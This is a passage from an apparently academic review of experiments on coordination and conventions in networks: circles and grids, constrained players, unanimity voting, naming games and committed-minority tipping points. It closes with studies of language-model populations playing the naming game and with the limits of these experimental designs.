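| Circle | 8 | 2 | 28% | 2 | 5 |
| Circle | 16 | 4 | 34% | 1 | 4 |
| Grid with edges that wrap round | 16 | 4 | 61% | 5 | 1 |

If everyone had played best responses, no circle of eight people could have reached all-B after anyone had played A. One neighbour playing A is half of a person's neighbours, more than the 30% needed to make A the best response, so both neighbours of each A player would have played A in the next round. In the first round 31% of choices were A, yet five of the eight circles reached all-B, after four or five rounds on average, and four of them stayed there.

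After a round in which all her neighbours had made the same choice, a student made that choice between 89% and 98% of the time, depending on the network. Students often departed from best response when their neighbours were evenly split. A then pays 70 and B only 50, but students chose A 47% of the time on the circle of eight and 30% of the time in the groups of three. With four neighbours, they chose it 53% of the time on the circle and 58% on the grid. On the circles and the grid, they behaved roughly as if the threshold for choosing A were one half instead of 30%, and at one half A has no advantage that would help it spread.

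Foresight seems to be part of the reason. On the circle of eight, the share choosing A after an even split rose from 40% in the first ten rounds to 60% in the last ten. A student who hopes to bring her neighbours round to B may accept an early loss because many rounds remain to recover it. Young expected this behaviour in small communities, where one person's example can matter. Habit also had a large effect. After an even split on the same circle, students who had just played A did so again 82% of the time, while those who had just played B switched to A 20% of the time. Some of this gap may reflect lasting differences between students rather than habit.

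A did significantly better on the grid than on the circle, the opposite of what the theory predicts, although both groups had the same instructions. At a threshold of 30%, two adjacent adopters are enough for A to spread round a circle where each player has four neighbours, but a few adopters are not enough for it to spread across a large grid, because the grid's contagion threshold is 1/4.

Berninghaus and colleagues explain this by how often neighbours switched actions. Students switched in 14.1% of decisions on the grid and 10.9% on the circle, and those who had seen their neighbours switch more often were more likely to choose the safe action. When the economists simulated the same decision rule on both networks, the grid again produced more switching, so the shape of the network alone can explain the difference. No population on the grid settled into a split, although the grid has equilibria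 in which 8 or 12 people choose B and the rest choose A.

In another version, each student earned the lower of her two match payoffs instead of their average. Best responses are the same in both versions, but choosing B when the neighbours are split now earns 50 points less than choosing A, instead of 20 less. On the circle of eight, A's share of all choices rose from 28% to 75%. This is consistent with the logit rule, which assumes that people are less likely to make a mistake when it loses them more points. In the groups of three, A's share rose only from 12% to 15%. There each person deals directly with everybody, and most groups had reached all-B within a few rounds.

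Other experiments of this type disagree about whether the network matters. *Coordination and cooperation in local, random and small world networks* (Cassar, 2007) found that subjects tended towards the payoff-dominant action on all three kinds of network, and significantly more often on small-world networks, which combine mostly local links with a few long ones. Buskens and Snijders report that her networks had 18 people. They also list an experiment with networks of six that found no effect, and one that found no difference between a random network and a cliquish one. They suspect that networks make a difference only for some payoffs, which would explain much of the conflict. None of these results fit the prediction that risk dominance determines the convention, but that prediction is about the long run, and subjects who start on the payoff-dominant action and stop after 20 rounds have had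 little time to leave it.

### When one person cannot switch

Corbae and Duffy (2007), in *Experiments with Network Formation*, tested contagion more directly. In each game, they forced one member of a group of four to play the safe action in every round, and only that member knew who had been chosen. The safe action always paid 35, while the risky action paid 60 against a neighbour who also took it and nothing against one who did not. Each player's payoff was the average over her neighbours.

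The effect of one person who must play safe should depend on the network. In a ring of four, each of her two neighbours has one partner playing safe and can earn only 30 from the risky action, so both switch to the safe action, and the fourth person then switches too. If everyone is linked, each of the others has one such partner out of three and earns 40 from the risky action, so they all keep playing it. In two separate pairs, only her partner switches. Once play has settled, a person who does not know in advance whether she will be the constrained one can expect about 47.5 per round in pairs, 38.75 when everyone is linked, and 35 in the ring.

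After a first game on an imposed network, the subjects could propose links, which formed only if both sides wanted them. Groups that had started in pairs chose pairs again 77% of the time. Groups that had started in a ring or fully linked returned to that network less than 3% of the time and formed pairs 25–30% of the time. Once a group had chosen pairs, it kept them for the rest of the session. More than 75% of choices between the risky and the safe action matched the most rewarding equilibrium.

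In a version without the constrained person, subjects on every network nearly always coordinated on the risky, better-paid action. The groups had only four people and nobody was forced to deviate, so contagion had no starting point.

### Paid only for unanimity

*Behavioral experiments on biased voting in networks* (Kearns, Judd and colleagues, 2009) reports the experiment that most sharply sets private preference against agreement. In a single session, 36 students at the University of Pennsylvania played 81 one-minute games. Each student controlled one position in a network of about 101 links, saw only her neighbours' current colours, and could switch her own between red and blue at any time. Everyone earned money if all 36 had the same colour before the minute ended, and nobody earned anything otherwise. Some students earned more if the group agreed on red, and others if it agreed on blue.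 The two amounts were $1.25 and $0.75 when preferences were weak, and $1.50 and $0.50 when they were strong.

These payoffs differ from the material-plus-network formula because matching a neighbour is worth nothing unless everyone matches. In a divided group where at least two people hold each colour, nobody can change their payoff by switching alone, so every such pattern is an equilibrium. Best response therefore predicts very little, and the results show how people handle a conflict that the theory doesn't resolve.

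The students reached unanimity in 55 of the 81 games, taking 44 seconds on average. In 54 games, half the students preferred one colour and half the other. In the other 27, a minority of 6, 9 or 14 students preferred one colour and held the best-connected positions in the network.

| Type of game | Unanimous |
|---|---|
| Equal groups, links placed at random | 11 of 27 |
| Equal groups, a few people with very many links | 20 of 27 |
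| Well-connected minority against the majority | 24 of 27 |

In all 24 minority games that ended in agreement, the whole group settled on the minority's colour. Players typically rushed to the majority's colour at first, and the well-connected minority then reversed the trend. When the minority had only six members, the group on average moved away from the eventual winning colour during the first 20 seconds. Six of the 36 players could thus decide the outcome for the rest, but only from positions where many others saw them.

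With two equal groups, the students agreed more often when most links ran between people with opposite preferences (14 of 18 games) than when most links ran within the groups or the two kinds were balanced (17 of 36). This fits Morris's idea of cohesion, although a group that has not agreed after a minute may not have reached a stable division.

Groups agreed least often when both sides had strong preferences. In that case 14 of 27 games ended in agreement, against 19 when both sides had weak preferences and 22 when one side's were strong and the other's weak. In 18 of those 22, the side with strong preferences got its colour. Students who spent more time on their preferred colour while most of their neighbours had the other tended to earn more over the session, with a correlation of 0.43. But even the top earner gave way in 27 of the 55 games that ended in agreement.

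Kearns and colleagues reproduced some of this with a simple rule. A simulated player chooses each colour with probability proportional to what it pays her multiplied by the share of her neighbours who have it. With strong preferences, her favourite pays 1.50 and the other colour 0.50, so she picks her favourite 75% of the time when her neighbours are evenly split. If only a quarter of them have it, she picks it half the time, because 1.50 × 1/4 equals 0.50 × 3/4. The time the simulated players took to agree correlated at 0.60 with the time the students took.

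The same 36 students played all 81 games, so the results are weaker evidence about people in general than results from 81 separate groups would be. The software reassigned positions at random for each game and shuffled the colours on students' screens, so they could not agree to play red in every game.

Judd, Kearns and Vorobeychik (2010), in *Behavioral dynamics and influence in networked coloring and consensus*, compared a task in which people had to match their neighbours with one in which they had to differ from them. Long-distance links helped people agree but made it harder for them to differ.

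Lim and Neary ran the game with two opposed groups in which everyone interacts with everyone. Subjects mostly played the best response to the previous round. How often they departed from it depended on the payoff from the best response, not the payoff from departing, and differed between the groups. This is evidence against the assumption that all mistakes are equally likely.

### Agreeing on a name

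Centola and Baronchelli (2015), in *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, removed the difference in quality between actions and the reward for general agreement. They recruited people online, assigned them to positions in a network, and showed them all the same picture of a face. In each round, each person met a randomly chosen neighbour, and both typed a name for the face without seeing the other's. If the names matched, both gained $0.50. Otherwise both lost $0.25, though no balance could fall below zero. Each then saw what the other had typed. Players did not know how many people were in the game, how many neighbours they had or whom they were meeting.

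In this setting a player chooses a name afresh at each meeting, whereas in the network model she uses one action with all her neighbours. She still cannot tailor her choice to a neighbour, because she doesn't know which one she is facing. If a share s of her neighbours use a name, typing it earns 0.5s − 0.25(1 − s) = 0.75s − 0.25 on average, so her best choice is the most common name among her neighbours. This payoff has the share form with a weight of 0.75 and no material gap, but with as many actions as people can think of.

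With 24 people, the networks gave very different results.

| | Ring, four neighbours each | Random, four neighbours each | Anyone can meet anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs matching after 25 rounds | Under 75% | Under 75% | 100% |
| Most popular name | About 33% of people | About 33% of people | Everyone, by rounds 20–22 |

On the ring, people matched their neighbours quickly, in some trials half the time by the fourth round, but groups using different names then met at borders where neither side gave way. The random network has no neighbourhoods like the ring's, but groups formed there too because people repeatedly met the same four partners. In the fully mixed population, people seldom met the same partner again, so they matched less often at first, but no local groups could form and one name then took over. The results were similar with 48 people, and a fully mixed population of 96 agreed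 on one name in about the same number of rounds. To check that familiar names were not driving the outcome, the two researchers ran trials with a fixed list of ten names, in a different order for each person, and got the same results.

Ellison found that local interaction is faster, but he studied how a risk-dominant action replaces an established one. That requires a small cluster to form and survive, and clusters survive more easily on a ring. When all the names are new and equally good, a ring helps every cluster survive, whichever name it uses.

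The experiment lasted only about 25 to 30 rounds, so a person on the ring met each neighbour six or seven times. In simulations of naming games on rings and grids, local groups slowly merge, so the split might not have lasted in a longer game. Still, the experiment shows that people with four contacts each can keep several conventions going throughout a game of this length, without any difference in taste.

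### Overturning a name

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) reports a later experiment in which researchers let a fully mixed group agree on a name and then tried to change it. Players now gained $0.10 for each match and lost $0.10 for each failure. Once the group had settled on a name, confederates whom the other players could not identify all began using a different one and stuck to it. The confederates made up less than 25% of the group in five trials and at least 25% in the other five. The largest minority that failed to change the name was 21% of the group, and the smallest that succeeded was 25%.

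The material-plus-network payoff seems to predict a much higher threshold. If two names are equally good, a best responder who knows what everybody uses goes with the majority, so a minority would have to grow to half the population to change the convention. The lower threshold follows if people judge from a few recent meetings. In Centola and colleagues' model, each person types the name she has seen most often in her last 12 meetings. This rule predicted about 80% of the subjects' choices, and in simulations of large populations the threshold was 24.2%.

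A short calculation shows how a quarter of the population can be enough to change the convention. If 25% use the new name, a person with 12 memories finds it in most of them 1.4% of the time and in exactly half of them 4% of the time. The few people who switch as a result raise the share that others see, so slightly more people switch. Below about 24%, this process stops with the old name still dominant. Above that, it continues until everyone uses the new name. Chance is less likely to mislead people with longer memories, and the threshold rises to about 40% when they remember 100 meetings.

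The simulations also show that a committed minority can overturn the old name even when matching on it has twice the payoff of matching on the new one. When the new name has twice the payoff, a minority of less than 10% is enough. On sparse random networks, the threshold falls slightly but stays above 20%. The experiment with people tested none of these variations, and its ten trials can locate the threshold only roughly because each confederate in a group of 20 is 5% of the population.

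*Predicting social tipping and norm change in controlled experiments* (James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Simon Siegenthaler, 2021) comes closer to a conflict between material and matching payoffs. Subjects paid a penalty for acting differently from others, while the benefit of a new action gradually rose. A threshold model correctly predicted in 96% of cases whether a group would abandon the old action. Groups often kept to the old action long after it had become harmful. This happened even when members set the penalty themselves, because they set it too high. Most groups changed when their members were helped to reach a common understanding of the benefits.

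### Language models in the same game

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, replaced the people in the naming game with large language models. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes the set-up. In each round, two of 24 agents each picked one of ten names, gaining 100 points for a match and losing 50 otherwise. Each agent saw its last five meetings and was told to maximise its points, but did not know that it belonged to a population.

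The agents settled on shared names. Across repeated runs, some names won more often than others, although individual agents showed no preference for them at the start. Such a bias can arise if a model chooses evenly when its memory is empty but favours one name when its memory is mixed, and repeated meetings then amplify that preference. The bias acts like a small payoff advantage, even though all names have the same payoff. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) studied how the bias depends on population size in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, using eleven pairs of competing words and four models. Above a certain size, repeated runs always produced the same winner. That fits the earlier result for random starts, where a small advantage outweighs luck once the population is large.

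Ashery and colleagues also planted committed minorities, and the share needed to overturn a name ranged from 2% to 67% depending on the model. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) repeated the test with twelve models. The critical share could be estimated for seven of them. It was 20% for two and 30% or more for five, compared with 21% to 25% in the experiment with people. For two other models, no minority of any size tested overturned the name.

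Critics objected that the models may just be reproducing what their training text says about naming games. Ashery and colleagues answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that they had wanted to see how these populations behave in a standard setting, and pointed to the collective bias and the tipping points. The later results weaken the objection somewhat, since models that merely recalled the human experiment should have tipped near 25%, but they equally weaken the case for using the models as stand-ins for people.

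Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated the game on networks of 1,000 to 100,000 agents. Running a language model for every choice would have been too expensive, so their agents drew words with probabilities that Flint and colleagues had extracted from four models. Of 44 combinations of model and word pair, 42 reached agreement in every run on every network, including sparse random networks where each agent had four neighbours. For three of the models, agreement took up to twelve times longer on sparse networks. People in the random network with four neighbours each did not agree within 25 rounds, but these simulations could run for 100,000 rounds, so the two results are compatible.

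Fixed neighbours sometimes made agreement possible. With the words "young" and "old", agents based on Llama 3.1 never agreed in fully mixed populations of 1,000 or more, but always did when each agent kept the same four neighbours. When the researchers reshuffled the links before every meeting, the agents no longer agreed, so agreement depended on neighbours building up a shared history.

How large a committed minority had to be depended strongly on its position in the network. On networks where a few agents had very many links, the median share needed was 3% if the committed agents held the best-connected positions, 16% if they were placed at random, and 35% if they held the least-connected ones. The minority's success among the Pennsylvania students followed the same pattern. For some models, randomly placed minorities also had lower thresholds on sparse networks than in fully mixed populations.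 For Phi-4, the median was 10–13% when each agent had four neighbours and 26–29% when everyone could meet everyone. For Llama, the order was reversed in one of the two directions of change.

### What the designs leave out

These experiments used populations of 3 to 96 people. On a 16-person grid whose edges wrap round, each row has only four people, which leaves hardly any room for the borders, corners and growing rectangles that decide the outcome on a large grid. The theorems about random starts also depend on the population being large enough to contain a favourable cluster somewhere, and a circle of eight may well not have one.

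The sessions were also short. On a circle where each player has four neighbours, a risk-dominant action needs roughly 10,000 rounds to take over if people err once in a hundred choices, but the Karlsruhe students played only 20 rounds. Their choices in the first few rounds therefore affected the outcome much more than they would in the long run that stochastic stability describes. A higher error rate would shorten the wait, but experimenters cannot easily raise it without giving subjects a different game.

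Most of the payoffs were averages over neighbours or came from one meeting at a time. Both give the share form, and none of these experiments tests whether people with more contacts are harder to move, as the count form predicts. Testing this would require paying subjects with different numbers of neighbours a fixed amount for each match, plus a single bonus for one of the actions.

The experimenters also chose how much a match was worth compared with the better action. Andreoni and his co-authors let subjects set the penalty for not matching, but only within a game the researchers had designed. An experiment can show that people abandon a better action when the reward for matching is large enough, but it cannot measure how much better a new messaging program must be before someone gives up talking to her family on the old one. Subjects in these experiments are anonymous strangers. Random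 assignment rules out the possibility that smokers simply befriend smokers, but it also removes the relationships that give a real match most of its value.
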